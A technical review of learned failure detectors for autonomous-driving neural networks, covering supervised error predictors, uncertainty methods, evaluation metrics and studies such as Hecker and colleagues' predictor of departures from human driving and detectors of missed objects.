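# Learned failure detectors for autonomous driving: error predictors, reconstruction error and uncertainty

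## What a failure detector does and how it is judged

Self-driving cars use neural networks, some for perception, which means turning camera images into a description of the scene, such as where the pedestrians and lane edges are. Others compute a steering angle and a speed directly from the images. Both kinds make mistakes, and their raw output gives little sign of which frames they got wrong. A failure detector is a second component that runs alongside such a network (the main model) and estimates how likely it is to fail as the car drives. When this score passes a threshold, the detector raises an alarm, and the car can hand control to a human, slow down, switch to another sensor or stop.

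The main model's own confidence is an unreliable failure detector. A classifier usually ends in a softmax, a step that rescales its class scores so that they add up to one, but the largest score should not be read as the probability that the classifier is right. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) illustrate how a network can extrapolate to an unjustified softmax output of 1 far from its training data. Aravantinos and Schlicht, in *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain*, partly attribute the problem to training, where the target for each image assigns all the probability to one class and so rewards overconfident output.

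They also point out, as machine-learning papers often do not, that safety is a property of the whole car and that no technique makes a single network "safe". A failure detector helps only if it notices the main model's failure and a sensible response follows, because it does not make the model fail less often.

### Unfamiliar, wrong and dangerous

Unfamiliar inputs, wrong outputs and dangerous outcomes often occur together, and much of the literature doesn't clearly separate them, but each can occur without the other two. Suppose a car whose training images all come from summer meets its first snowfall, and the network still finds the lane correctly. The input is unfamiliar, but the output is right and nobody is in danger. Now suppose that on a dry afternoon, on a familiar street, the network misses a parked car 100 metres ahead while the vehicle rolls at walking pace, then detects it a few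 frames later. The output was wrong, but nobody was at risk. If another driver runs a red light and hits the car on a familiar street while every network output is correct, the outcome is dangerous but there is no model error to detect.

It is possible to measure how often unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions occur separately. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, tested classifiers of small photographs and house numbers, a much simpler task than driving. When they brightened the test photographs by a factor of two, one network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, so it still labelled about four in five of the altered images correctly. The same network mislabelled 127 of the 50,000 images it had trained on, even though training images are the most familiar inputs a network can receive.

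They then simulated a perfect novelty detector, where novelty is the distance of an input from the training data (much of the literature says "out of distribution" instead). They knew which test images came from foreign sources, so they could simulate rejecting every foreign image and accepting every familiar one. They did this for 27 foreign datasets and two network designs. When the foreign images showed classes absent from training, the detector caught a median of less than 93% of the network's errors. It did worse on images that had been blurred, brightened or pixelated, and on images that an attacker had altered to fool the network.

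Even the 93% figure probably overstates how useful novelty is for finding errors. A perfect novelty detector catches only the errors that fall on foreign inputs, so the share it catches depends on how many foreign inputs the test contains. Suppose that on a road 1 frame in 100 is foreign, that the model gets every foreign frame wrong, and that it errs on 6.3% of the rest, as the photograph classifier did. In 10,000 frames, the model would then make 100 errors on foreign frames and about 624 on familiar ones, and the perfect novelty detector would catch 14% of all the errors.

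Guérin and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge detectors by whether they catch the main model's errors, whatever the input looks like. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) uses the same standard to study alarm thresholds, and *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which covers camera-based aircraft landing, repeats that novelty is at best a rough proxy for error. This standard seems right for testing, but novelty can still be a useful signal because a novelty score needs no record of past errors, which is expensive to collect.

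Most failure detectors try to catch wrong outputs, and less attention has gone to when those errors become dangerous. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, cite work on an obstacle detector whose errors threatened the vehicle only at certain speeds and distances. They suggest building failure detectors around those conditions, and found that nobody had yet done so.

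Unlike the label of a photograph, a steering angle is never exactly right, so every study also needs a rule, called a failure label, for deciding which frames or stretches of time count as failures. Aravantinos and Schlicht argue that this rule should follow from the car's safety requirements. Missing a pedestrian and missing a bicycle would then count as separate faults, as would errors of up to 5° and up to 10° in the direction an object faces. Two detectors with the same published accuracy may be solving quite different problems if their failure labels differ.

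### Three families of detector

A supervised error predictor learns from the main model's past errors to judge whether it is likely to err on similar scenes. The developer runs the main model over data with known answers, records where and how badly it went wrong, and trains another model to predict those errors from the input. *IVOA* (2019), a study of obstacle avoidance, calls this more rigorous than relying on the main model's own uncertainty, and notes that the predictor can be trained without knowing how the main model works. However, the predictor does need failures to learn from. *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (2021) treats learning catastrophic navigation failures directly as intractable, because they happen too rarely to provide the training data. It instead predicts perception errors first, then estimates how likely a navigation failure is given those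 errors.

The approach goes back to work outside cars. In *Predicting Failures of Vision Systems*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2014) trained a predictor called ALERT on 14 generic kinds of image feature, such as colour, texture and edge direction. ALERT ranked images by how badly programs for scene labelling, vanishing-point estimation and photo memorability would do on them, without running those programs, and did clearly better than chance. In *Introspective Perception*, Daftry, Zeng and colleagues (2016) applied the idea to a small drone flying through forest with a single forward camera. Their detector combined a network for still frames with a network for optical flow, the apparent motion between frames. They used a stereo camera to label each frame with the fraction of candidate flight paths that the single-camera system had correctly judged free of collision or not. They trained on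 50,000 images and validated on 10,000. In flight, a score above 0.5 triggered three seconds of movement without rotation to get the camera a better view. The drone flew more than 1,000 metres on average without crashing. Because those flights tested the detector and the escape manoeuvre together, they don't show how much the detector contributed.

Zhang and colleagues argue that a second model may be able to predict errors that better training of the first would not have removed. Knowing that an answer is wrong often gives little information about which answer is right. Scene labelling, for example, has an astronomical number of possible outputs, and rejecting one rules out almost none of the others. They add that some vision systems do not learn at all, and that a predictor can draw on features of the whole image that a system working patch by patch never uses. Their argument is weaker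 for a yes-or-no classifier, where knowing that one answer is wrong determines the right one. There, they say, a predictor mostly identifies images on which nobody should trust the output, such as a greyscale photo given to a classifier for the colour red.

The two founding papers disagree on how a learned predictor compares with the main system's own confidence. Zhang and colleagues found that the system's confidence often did better, and that adding the two scores beat either alone. Daftry and colleagues found that their predictor beat the average variance of the drone's depth estimates, which was close to chance for the least accurate of the three depth systems they tried. The results may differ because a system's confidence is about as reliable as its predictions. This would fit another 2014 result, in which ALERT overtook the classifiers' confidence on most of four datasets once the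 classifiers had to handle categories absent from their training.

One family of detectors scores how much a scene differs from the training data, without using failure labels. A common version is the autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. The score is the reconstruction error, which is the difference between the image and its rebuilt copy. A novel scene does not always cause an error, and Ferreira and colleagues raise a further problem. Two networks trained on the same images may not learn the same features, so the main model may handle well a scene that the autoencoder reconstructs poorly, and vice versa.

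Uncertainty-based detectors obtain several predictions for the same input, usually by one of two methods, and use the spread of those predictions as the score.

Monte Carlo dropout, from Gal and Ghahramani, reuses a training technique. Dropout sets a random selection of a network's units to zero at each training step, to stop the network from fitting the training data too closely, and engineers normally switch it off afterwards. Gal and Ghahramani leave it on. They pass the same input through the network T times, with different units off each time, and treat the results as a sample. Their justification is a proof that dropout training approximates Bayesian inference in a deep Gaussian process, a statistical model that yields a distribution of possible functions where an ordinary network yields one. For a single output y, such as a steering angle, the variance is

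variance ≈ (y₁² + y₂² + … + y_T²) / T − ȳ² + 1/τ

where ȳ is the mean of the T outputs. The constant τ, the model's precision, comes from training settings such as the dropout probability and the number of training examples. It is the same for every image, so it cannot change which of two frames scores higher, and a detector can leave it out.

In an invented example, two frames get five passes each. On a clear road, the passes give steering angles of 4, 5, 6, 5 and 5 degrees. The mean is 5, the mean of the squares is 25.4, and the variance is 25.4 − 25 = 0.4. On a road half covered in snow, they give −5, 12, 5, 1 and 12 degrees. The mean is also 5, so the car would steer identically, but the mean of the squares is 67.8 and the variance is 42.8. A detector with a threshold between 0.4 and 42.8 raises an alarm only on the second frame.

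A deep ensemble replaces the five passes with five networks. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, train each network on the whole dataset, from different random starting weights and with the data in a different random order, and recommend five as the default. Each network m outputs a mean μₘ and also its own variance σₘ², an estimate of the noise in the answer. With μ* as the average of the means, the combined variance over M networks is

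σ*² = [(σ₁² + μ₁²) + … + (σ_M² + μ_M²)] / M − μ*²

which works out as the average of the networks' own variances plus the spread of their means. If five networks gave the steering angles above and each reported a variance of 1, the totals would be 1.4 and 43.8. Many driving networks output only an angle, which leaves just the spread. On a small test problem Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found the spread alone inferior to the version with learned variances.

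Monte Carlo dropout needs one trained network and several passes per frame. An ensemble also requires training several networks, but they share no weights. Ferreira and colleagues, reviewing the field at the end of 2024, judged that approximate uncertainty methods were either too slow for real-time use or too unreliable for safety-critical systems. However, *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) reports small ensembles that caught most misbehaviours of a simulated car without a false alarm. Even with more computing power, networks trained on the same images can make the same mistake, and the spread of their predictions is then small although the answer is wrong.

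### Measuring the alarms

Nearly all the usual measures are calculated from four counts. Suppose a recording contains 1,000 short windows of driving, 50 of which include a failure, and the detector raises 80 alarms, 40 of them during windows with a failure.

- Recall is the share of real failures with an alarm: 40 of 50, or 80%. It is also called the true positive rate, and it corresponds to what Aravantinos and Schlicht call diagnostic coverage, the term in the car industry's safety standard ISO 26262.
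- The false-alarm rate is the share of failure-free windows with an alarm: 40 of 950, or 4.2%.
- Precision is the share of alarms that were real: 40 of 80, or 50%.

F-beta folds precision and recall into one number:

F-beta = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

With β = 1, precision and recall count equally, and the example scores 0.62. With β = 3, recall counts for more, and the score rises to 0.75. Choosing β means judging how much worse a missed failure is than a false alarm, so the choice deserves as much scrutiny as the score.

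All of these depend on the threshold. When it is lowered, recall and the false-alarm rate each rise or stay the same. AUROC avoids the need to choose a threshold. It is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-alarm rate across all thresholds, and it equals the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen non-failure, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Average precision also uses every threshold, but it averages precision over the levels of recall, and its chance level is the share of failures in the data.

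AUROC and average precision can differ widely when failures are rare. For example, a detector might rank five frames, from highest score to lowest, as failure, fine, failure, fine, fine. Of the six possible pairs of a failure and a fine frame, five are in the right order, so AUROC is 0.83. Precision is 1 at the first failure and 2/3 at the second, so average precision is also 0.83. Replacing each fine frame with ten like it makes failures rarer without changing the detector. AUROC stays at 0.83, but precision at the second failure drops to 2/12 and average precision falls to 0.58.

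Another kind of measure plots the main model's error on the frames that remain after the detector rejects those with the most suspicious scores, as the share rejected varies. The curve is flat for a useless detector and falls fastest for a perfect one, which rejects the worst frames first. Daftry and colleagues plotted error this way, and Zhang and colleagues plotted accuracy. (Both papers describe the horizontal axis as the share of images refused but compute it as the share kept, which makes the graphs easy to misread.) *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Hecker, Dai and Van Gool, 2018) uses a similar curve, which plots the reduction in failures against the percentage of time a human drives. These curves are useful because they show how many frames must be rejected, or how much a human must drive, to achieve a given improvement. A detector that removes half the failures by rejecting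 half the frames is no better than rejecting frames at random.

Zhang and colleagues also gave +1 point for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With these scores, declining gives a better expected score only when the chance of error is above two thirds. In general, if a wrong answer loses C points, declining is better when the chance of error exceeds 1/(1 + C), which is 10% at C = 9. Whether their predictor was useful depended on the size of this penalty. It helped for C between 0.14 and 9 in the most favourable of six applications, but only between 0.41 and 0.67 in the least favourable.

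The warning time between the alarm and the failure matters as much as a test's score, because an alarm that arrives with the collision has no practical use. The type of test matters just as much. An open-loop test uses recorded data, while in a closed-loop test the model's outputs steer the vehicle. A small steering error doesn't affect the next frame of a recording, but in a moving car it changes what the camera sees next, and errors can build up. The forest drone was tested both ways, which is unusual for early work.

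### What a 1% false-alarm rate means on the road

An hour of driving contains 1,200 three-second windows, so even a 1% false-alarm rate means about 12 false alarms an hour.

Now suppose the main model fails once in ten hours and the detector's recall is 90%. Ten hours contain 12,000 windows, in which the detector raises about 120 false alarms and, on average, 0.9 true ones. Its precision is therefore 0.9 / 120.9, or about 0.7%. The same detector has an AUROC of at least 0.89, and its precision would be 83% on a test set where 5% of windows contain failures. For half of its alarms on the road to be real, it could raise only one false alarm in about 13,000 windows.

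This calculation slightly overstates the disruption in real driving, because false alarms tend to cluster. A minute of fog might trigger alarms in twenty consecutive windows, which a driver would experience as one interruption. How much the remaining false alarms matter depends on what the alarm does. Twelve an hour may be acceptable if the alarm only marks frames for engineers to review later, but false alarms that make the car brake are themselves a hazard.

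## Learning to predict when a driving model departs from a human driver

Crashes are too rare to train a supervised error predictor, but developers can use recordings of ordinary human driving instead. They count a failure wherever the driving model's steering or speed differs enough from the human's, so nobody has to label images or damage a car. Hecker and colleagues trained their 2018 predictor this way, in what they believed was the first attempt to predict the failures of a driving model. It estimates what they called "scene drivability", which is how easy a scene is for one particular driving model, so a new driving model needs a new predictor.

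### How a steering error becomes a failure label

The driving model works at four samples a second. For each sample, the recording holds the human's steering-wheel angle A and speed S, and the model outputs its own angle A′ and speed S′. The sample is a failure if either error reaches its threshold, T_a for the angle or T_s for the speed:

g(t) = 1 if |A(t) − A′(t)| ≥ T_a or |S(t) − S′(t)| ≥ T_s; otherwise g(t) = 0

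To allow some warning time, the predictor's target covers the current sample and the next eight, which span two seconds:

G(t) = 1 if any of g(t), g(t+1), …, g(t+8) equals 1; otherwise G(t) = 0

Hecker and colleagues call a window "hazardous" when G is 1 and "safe" when it is 0. They trained three predictors for the same driving model, with steering and speed thresholds of 5° and 2 km/h, 7° and 3 km/h, and 10° and 5 km/h. The driving model's mean error was 3.66° in steering and about 0.5 km/h in speed, so steering probably caused most of the failures.

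Suppose the thresholds are at their tightest, and the human holds the wheel at 3° and drives at 50 km/h while the model outputs 6° and 49 km/h. Both errors are within the thresholds. The human then turns the wheel to 20° for a bend 1.5 seconds later, but the model outputs 12°. This 8° error is a failure, so the window that began 1.5 seconds earlier is hazardous, even if the speeds match.

A single bad sample makes the nine consecutive windows that contain it hazardous. If 5% of samples were bad and fell at random, 37% of windows would be hazardous. Real errors cluster, so the share would be lower, but still above 5%. The thresholds are also strict, because they apply to the steering wheel, and turning it by 5° moves the front wheels of a typical car by less than half a degree.

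Because the window includes the present, a correct alarm can come as early as two seconds before the failure or as late as the failure itself. A companion paper, *End-to-End Learning of Driving Models with Surround-View Cameras and Route Planners* (Hecker, Dai and Van Gool, 2018), cites mean driver reaction times of 1.3 seconds for unexpected events and 0.7 seconds for expected ones. Even a two-second warning would leave a surprised driver only about 0.7 seconds to correct the car.

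### One design, three sets of data

The driving model and the predictor use the same network design. It takes four images from a forward camera on the roof, along with recent speeds and steering angles. A ResNet34, a standard image network already trained to classify everyday photographs, turns each image into a list of 1,024 numbers. Three LSTMs, which are networks that summarise sequences, then process the images, speeds and angles separately, and the network joins their outputs. The two models differ only in their last layers, which output a steering angle and a speed in the driving model and a label of safe or hazardous in the predictor.

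Hecker and colleagues say the shared layers save computation, since one pass through them could serve both tasks. However, they trained the driving model and the predictor on different data and let every layer of the image network change, so the two models' image networks probably have the same design but different weights, and a car would then have to run both networks.

The dataset contained about 150,000 short sequences, all recorded in Switzerland and divided into three equal sets. The driving model trained on the first set and then ran on the second, where its departures from the human driver provided the labels for training the predictor. The third set was used to test both.

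The predictor needs data that the driving model was not trained on, because a network makes fewer errors on its training images than on new ones. Suppose the driving model fails in 5% of the windows it trained on and in 20% of new ones. A predictor trained on the first kind would underestimate the failure rate on new windows by a factor of four. If the driving model had memorised the right response to a difficult junction, that junction would also be labelled "safe", and the predictor would learn to classify similar junctions as safe even where the driving model fails. Many of the failures left in the predictor's training data would be oddities, such as recording glitches.

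Measuring the driving model's errors on data it has not seen leaves only a third of the data for training it. A developer could instead train several driving models, each on a different part of the data, and collect each one's errors on the part it had not trained on. But those errors would come from models slightly different from the one in the car. Hecker and colleagues don't say whether they kept whole drives together when they divided the data. If neighbouring, nearly identical sequences fell into different sets, the driving model's recorded errors would still be too small.

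### What a safety gain of 350% can mean

To test the predictors, Hecker and colleagues ranked the test scenes by predicted risk and handed the riskiest share to the human. They compared this with a baseline in which the human drives the same share of the time at regular intervals. They call the improvement over the baseline a "safety gain" but give no formula for it.

At 10% manual driving, the gains are +6.9%, +23.1% and +52.5%, from the tightest threshold to the loosest. At 40% manual driving, the gain at the loosest threshold is +349.9%, which is too large for the most natural interpretations of "gain". It can't be the extra share of all failures removed, because that can't exceed 100%. It also can't be the relative increase in failures removed over the baseline. The baseline already removes about 40% of failures, so a perfect predictor could remove at most 2.5 times as many, a gain of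 150%.

The gain presumably compares the failures that remain. If the human drives a share p of the time, the baseline leaves 1 − p of the failures. A gain of g would then mean that the baseline leaves 1 + g times as many failures as the predictor does, so

share of failures left by the predictor = (1 − p) / (1 + g)

For the loosest threshold at 10% manual driving, this is 0.9 / 1.525 = 0.59, so handing a tenth of the driving to the human removes about 41% of the failures. The table lists the published gains, with the share of failures removed on this reading in brackets.

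| Thresholds | 10% manual driving | 25% manual driving | 40% manual driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5° and 2 km/h | +6.9% (16%) | +19.0% (37%) | +34.9% (56%) |
| 7° and 3 km/h | +23.1% (27%) | +64.7% (54%) | +116.2% (72%) |
| 10° and 5 km/h | +52.5% (41%) | +153.7% (70%) | +349.9% (87%) |

The bracketed figures are a reconstruction, but they follow the expected pattern. They never exceed 100%, and each further increase in manual driving generally removes fewer failures than the last, as it would if the human drove the riskiest scenes first.

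Hecker and colleagues suggest that the tightest threshold gives the smallest gains because noise in the recorded steering and speed matters more when small errors count. The gains may also be smaller because a tighter threshold labels more windows hazardous, so handing over the same share of the driving can remove only a smaller share of the failures. If half of all windows were hazardous, even a perfect predictor could remove only a fifth of the failures by handing over a tenth of the driving. Separating the two explanations would require knowing the share of hazardous windows at each threshold.

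The scoring is generous in other ways. It assumes that the human takes over instantly, even for isolated moments. It also counts all manual driving as free of failures, because the label defines the human as correct. Finally, it ranks the whole test set before choosing the riskiest tenth, which is possible only after the drive is over, while a detector in a car has to apply a threshold fixed in advance.

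Hecker and colleagues also compared their predictor with Monte Carlo dropout, which hands over the scenes where repeated passes through the driving model disagree most. They state that the trained predictor did significantly better, but show this only as curves, with no table of values. They don't say how many passes they used, and the network they describe includes no dropout layers, so it is hard to judge how strong this baseline was.

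### Junctions without a route

Hecker and colleagues report that the driving model failed more often at intersections, and acknowledge that this is largely because it had no information about where the car was going. It also failed on sharp corners, in congested traffic and on streets with many pedestrians.

At a junction, the label can record a failure that no driving model could have avoided. Suppose half the drivers in the training data turn the wheel 90° left at a fork and half turn it 90° right. A driving model trained on squared error minimises that error by steering straight ahead, which is 90° from what either group did. The predictor can predict this failure correctly just by recognising the fork, so a correct prediction doesn't show whether the model could have followed an instruction to turn left.

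This may also explain some of the advantage over Monte Carlo dropout. If every pass predicts driving straight ahead, the spread is small and dropout doesn't flag a failure, while a predictor trained on recorded errors has seen many failures at forks. A fairer test would have included a baseline that handed control to the human at every junction on the map. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) suggests that such a baseline could be strong, since in that audit the navigation command alone predicted much of a planner's disagreement with the human over heading.

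The companion paper gives some idea of how much the missing route matters. Hecker and colleagues trained driving networks with and without a planned route on 24 drives of about two hours, and tested them on six others. Adding video of a TomTom navigation screen cut the squared steering error of a front-camera network from 0.967 to 0.808, or about 16%. When the human drove at 30 km/h or less, which would include most junction turns, the error fell from 4.053 to 3.357, or about 17%. Giving the network the same route as a list of map coordinates did not help. Most of the error therefore remained even with a route, although squared error does not measure the number of failures above a threshold.

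Route information is still a problem for some newer planners. *Perception in Plan* (2025) shows one example in which its planner chooses the wrong road, and suggests that explicit navigation instructions might help.

### Different from the human, or dangerous

Hecker and colleagues acknowledge in the companion paper that a model turning left where the human turned right may be driving safely, but to the wrong place. Their label can also count it as a failure when the model brakes slightly earlier than the human or takes a different line through a wide bend.

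Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, measured how well a model's departure from a recorded driver predicts bad driving. They trained 45 steering networks, computed each one's error on recordings, and then let it drive in the CARLA simulator. The correlation between mean squared steering error and the share of trips completed was only 0.39 in absolute value among the half with the lowest error on recordings, tested in a town and weather absent from training. Of two networks with similar errors on recordings, one completed most of its trips, while the other crashed on every trip, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction.

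Part of their result favours threshold labels. The correlation rose to 0.64 when Codevilla and colleagues counted the frames whose error exceeded a set fraction of the human's steering angle. A large error in the middle of a turn can cause a crash while barely changing the average error, and a threshold counts it. But their threshold grew with the sharpness of the turn, whereas the failure predictor's label uses a fixed one. They also compared whole networks, while a detector has to compare moments within a single drive.

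*Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the detector's task, because it compares good and bad drives by the same model. A planner called VaVAM drove through simulated scenes reconstructed from real recordings. Its planned paths had a median distance from the human's path of 1.2 metres in drives that ended in a collision and 2.0 metres in drives it completed. A label based on distance from the human would therefore have rated the collision drives as better. Drives that end early may also leave less time to drift away from the human's path, which could account for some of the difference. In a second experiment, smoothing the paths of another planner, UniAD, moved them an average of 3 centimetres further from the human's but raised the driving score from 27.8 to 37.3.

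The 2018 predictor was tested only in open loop, which is especially limiting because the driving model received the speeds and steering angles that the human had just used. Every prediction therefore started from the human's course. In the companion paper, Hecker and colleagues measured how much these inputs help when predicting 0.3 seconds ahead. With a camera and the human's recent steering and speed, the squared steering error was 0.134. A network with those readings but no image had an error of 0.869, lower than the 0.967 of a network with a front camera but no readings and no route. They warned that on the road the readings would come from the model's own driving, where errors feed back and grow, and they removed the readings from the rest of that paper's experiments.

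The failure predictor also received the human's recent steering and speed. Slowing down before a junction suggests that the driver will turn, a clue that would be missing if the car were driving itself. *BATON* (2026), a benchmark for predicting when drivers take back control, excludes the driver's pedal and steering inputs for a similar reason.

### Predicting the error from a saliency map

Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang (2019), in *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems*, also trained a failure predictor on steering error but gave it a different input. Their main model was PilotNet, a small network with five convolutional and three fully connected layers that computes a steering angle from one camera image. They trained it on 54,000 images, without navigation data.

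For each image, they used VisualBackProp to produce a saliency map, a greyscale picture whose brightest areas contributed most to PilotNet's output. VisualBackProp averages the responses of the network's last convolutional layer into one coarse map. It enlarges this map to the size of the layer before, multiplies it point by point by that layer's averaged responses, and repeats until the map is as large as the image. A second network with PilotNet's design, the student, learned to predict the steering error from the map. In principle, the map can show that PilotNet responded to a shadow instead of the lane edge, which the camera image alone can't show.

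They also needed enough errors to learn from. Instead of using separate data, they deliberately undertrained the version of PilotNet that supplied the training examples, because an accurate network makes too few mistakes. This takes little extra effort, but the student may learn to predict errors that the finished network no longer makes.

When an error of 5° counted as a failure, saliency maps helped most in gentle steering. At steering angles between 0° and 30°, the student that used the maps caught 42% of failures, while an otherwise similar student that used camera images caught 18%. Between 30° and 60°, they caught 56% and 51% respectively. Between 60° and 90°, where PilotNet was weakest, both caught 68%.

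Mohseni and colleagues call these percentages "safety gained" and suggest that they compare well with those of the 2018 predictor. The figures aren't comparable, because theirs is recall, while the earlier one is apparently based on the failures left after a fixed amount of manual driving. They also give no false-alarm rate, and a detector that raised an alarm on every frame would have 100% recall. The comparison between maps and images is therefore uncertain too, as the student with maps may simply have raised more alarms. They describe the results as preliminary.

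### From departures to crashes

Simulators now make it practical to collect many actual driving failures, so a predictor no longer has to rely on disagreement with a human. *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Liang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2018 predictor as early work and also uses a two-second window. Its label marks the window before a collision, a red-light or stop-sign violation, or a departure from the planned route, recorded while the planner itself drove in CARLA. The planner has a route to follow, so turning a different way from a human no longer counts as a failure. Training, validation and testing used separate sets of 132, 44 and 44 routes. The detector reads the planner's internal representations rather than the camera image.

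On the DriveTransformer planner, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.833. The best rival, which measured how much the planner's recent paths and controls had changed, reached 0.715. At a 5% false-alarm rate, however, they performed almost equally: the new detector caught 49.7% of failures and the rival caught 50.5%. The new detector's mean warning time was 0.70 seconds with missed failures counted as zero, or about 1.4 seconds for the failures it caught. A 5% false-alarm rate would mean roughly three minutes of false alarms per hour of driving.

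Liang and colleagues chose the threshold for those figures on the test routes, which no developer could do before putting a detector in a car. They also chose a threshold on the validation routes and applied it unchanged to 220 new routes. For DriveTransformer, the detector caught 72% of the failures, with a false-alarm rate of 6.4%.

*Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) instead draws the planned path on the front-camera image and has a vision-language model, which handles both images and text, classify the path as safe or unsafe. The developer sets the largest acceptable chance of missing an unsafe path, and the method uses held-out labelled examples to keep the detector within that limit. This guarantee holds only if the examples come from the same distribution as the driving that follows, so labels collected in one city would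 not support it in another city with different traffic.

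## Flagging frames in which an object detector misses something

An object detector is a network that draws a box around each car, pedestrian or other object it finds, and gives every box a class and a confidence score. It can draw a box where there is no object, or it can miss an object that is there. A false box comes with a score that a failure detector can check. A missed object often leaves nothing to check, because the network either proposed no box or gave it such a low score that the software threw it away. The planner then treats that part of the road as empty. False boxes are also easier for people to notice, as Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues (2017), in *Failing to Learn*, point out, because they often make a test car stop or swerve for no reason. (Networks that label every pixel of an image avoid this particular problem, since every pixel gets a score.)

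The scores a network gives to the objects it finds can be a poor guide to what it missed. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, tested these scores on an object detector for lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. They ranked frames by their highest score, treating frames with lower values as more likely to contain a miss, and got an AUROC of 0.436, worse than chance. They think the likely reason is that frames with misses tend to contain more objects, so at least one object is more likely to score highly.

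### Disagreement between frames and between cameras

Object detectors that process each image separately often find a car in one frame and miss it in the next, although the two images are nearly identical. *Why Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2022) reported that the consistency of modern object detectors across video frames ranged from 83.2% to 97.1%, depending on the dataset. Ramanagopal and colleagues use these inconsistencies to find missed objects.

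The first method compares frames over time. A tracker, a program that follows a patch of image from frame to frame, carries earlier detections forward. If a tracked box has no matching detection in the current frame, it becomes a candidate miss. Two boxes match if the area they share is at least half of the area they cover together. The second method compares images from two cameras mounted side by side. It computes how far each object shifts between the two views, moves every detection from the right image into the left one, and checks for a match there.

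Many of the candidates are wrong, because the tracker can leave duplicate or loose boxes and a car that the right camera sees may be hidden from the left one. Ramanagopal and colleagues therefore trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to pick out the real misses. It uses 11 numbers for each candidate: its position, size and confidence, and the number, typical overlap and typical confidence of the detections and other candidates around it. The tracking version also uses the length of the track, though this mattered little. None of these numbers comes from inside the object detector, so the method works with any camera-based detector.

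They used a game engine to generate 104 driving sequences with 80,655 labelled pairs of stereo images. They trained the forest on 12 sequences and tested it on the other 92, counting only cars at least 25 pixels tall. They then ran the whole system on KITTI, a dataset of real driving, after training it only on synthetic images.

They found no earlier method to compare with and included no uncertainty baseline. They compared the forest with a naive detector that accepts every candidate, so the naive detector's average precision should be the share of candidates that are real. With tracking, the forest raised average precision on the game footage from 0.44 to 0.77 for SSD, the weakest of three object detectors, and from 0.67 to 0.86 for RRC, the strongest. With stereo, it raised average precision from 0.47 to 0.77 for SSD and from 0.81 to 0.93 for RRC. The best KITTI result was 0.94, for RRC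 with tracking, but the naive detector already scored 0.87 there, so most of that result comes from the disagreements and the forest adds 0.07.

These scores also cover only the candidates. A car that the object detector misses in every frame and from both cameras never becomes a candidate, so it can't lower the score. Ramanagopal and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't find such cars. Adding the recovered cars to the object detectors' output on KITTI is a more telling test. This raised the F1 score of the boxes from 84.0% to 87.5% for RRC, from 69.6% to 73.9% for SSD, and from 80.2% to 81.0% for Faster R-CNN.

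The two methods mostly find different misses. With RRC on KITTI, tracking flagged 1,335 misses and stereo flagged 1,509, but only 493 were in both sets. Tracking also needs an earlier detection. If a car pulls out of a driveway and the object detector first finds it ten frames later, the collision may already have happened. The method adds only about 5 milliseconds a frame to the tracking and stereo matching, but much of the paper is about searching recordings from test fleets. In Oxford, it flagged about twice as many errors at several junctions as at similar ones nearby, although nobody had labelled those images to confirm the errors.

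### Estimating accuracy from the network's activations

In *Did You Miss the Sign?* (2019), Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub trained an alarm for missed traffic signs on an object detector's internal features. Their later failure detector, described in *Per-frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection During Deployment* (2020), predicts whether accuracy on a whole frame will be low, instead of finding the missed object. Accuracy can be low for any reason, including false or badly placed boxes.

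Rahman and colleagues label a frame a failure if the detector's mean average precision (mAP) on it falls below a threshold λ. This standard score for object detectors is the average precision of the boxes for each class, averaged over the classes. Researchers usually compute it over a whole dataset, but Rahman and colleagues compute it for each image. They set λ at a chosen percentile of the scores on held-out images, so the developer decides what share of those images counts as failures.

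The failure detector reads the last convolutional layer in the backbone of a frozen object detector, a Faster R-CNN. The backbone is the part that turns the image into features. This layer holds several hundred maps or more, each showing how strongly one pattern appears in different parts of the image. The failure detector reduces each map to its mean, maximum and standard deviation and joins the results into one list, which a small network converts into a probability of failure. As in the 2018 predictor of driving errors, the failure detector learns from images on which the main model did not train. The object detector trained on 60% of the images and the failure detector on 20%, with the remaining 20% used for testing.

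The images came from KITTI and from BDD, a larger and more varied collection of driving videos. The objects were people and cars. One baseline used the average confidence of all boxes scoring above 0.5. The other counted those boxes, on the assumption that crowded scenes are harder. The table shows AUROC for both baselines and for the pooled activations, with two sizes of backbone.

| Trained on | Tested on | Backbone | Mean confidence | Number of boxes | Pooled activations |
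|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | KITTI | ResNet18 | 0.320 | 0.128 | 0.902 |
| KITTI | KITTI | ResNet50 | 0.358 | 0.110 | 0.846 |
| BDD | BDD | ResNet18 | 0.653 | 0.368 | 0.820 |
| BDD | BDD | ResNet50 | 0.665 | 0.363 | 0.795 |
| KITTI | BDD | ResNet18 | 0.623 | 0.465 | 0.856 |
| KITTI | BDD | ResNet50 | 0.710 | 0.497 | 0.825 |
| BDD | KITTI | ResNet18 | 0.507 | 0.381 | 0.696 |
| BDD | KITTI | ResNet50 | 0.566 | 0.447 | 0.587 |

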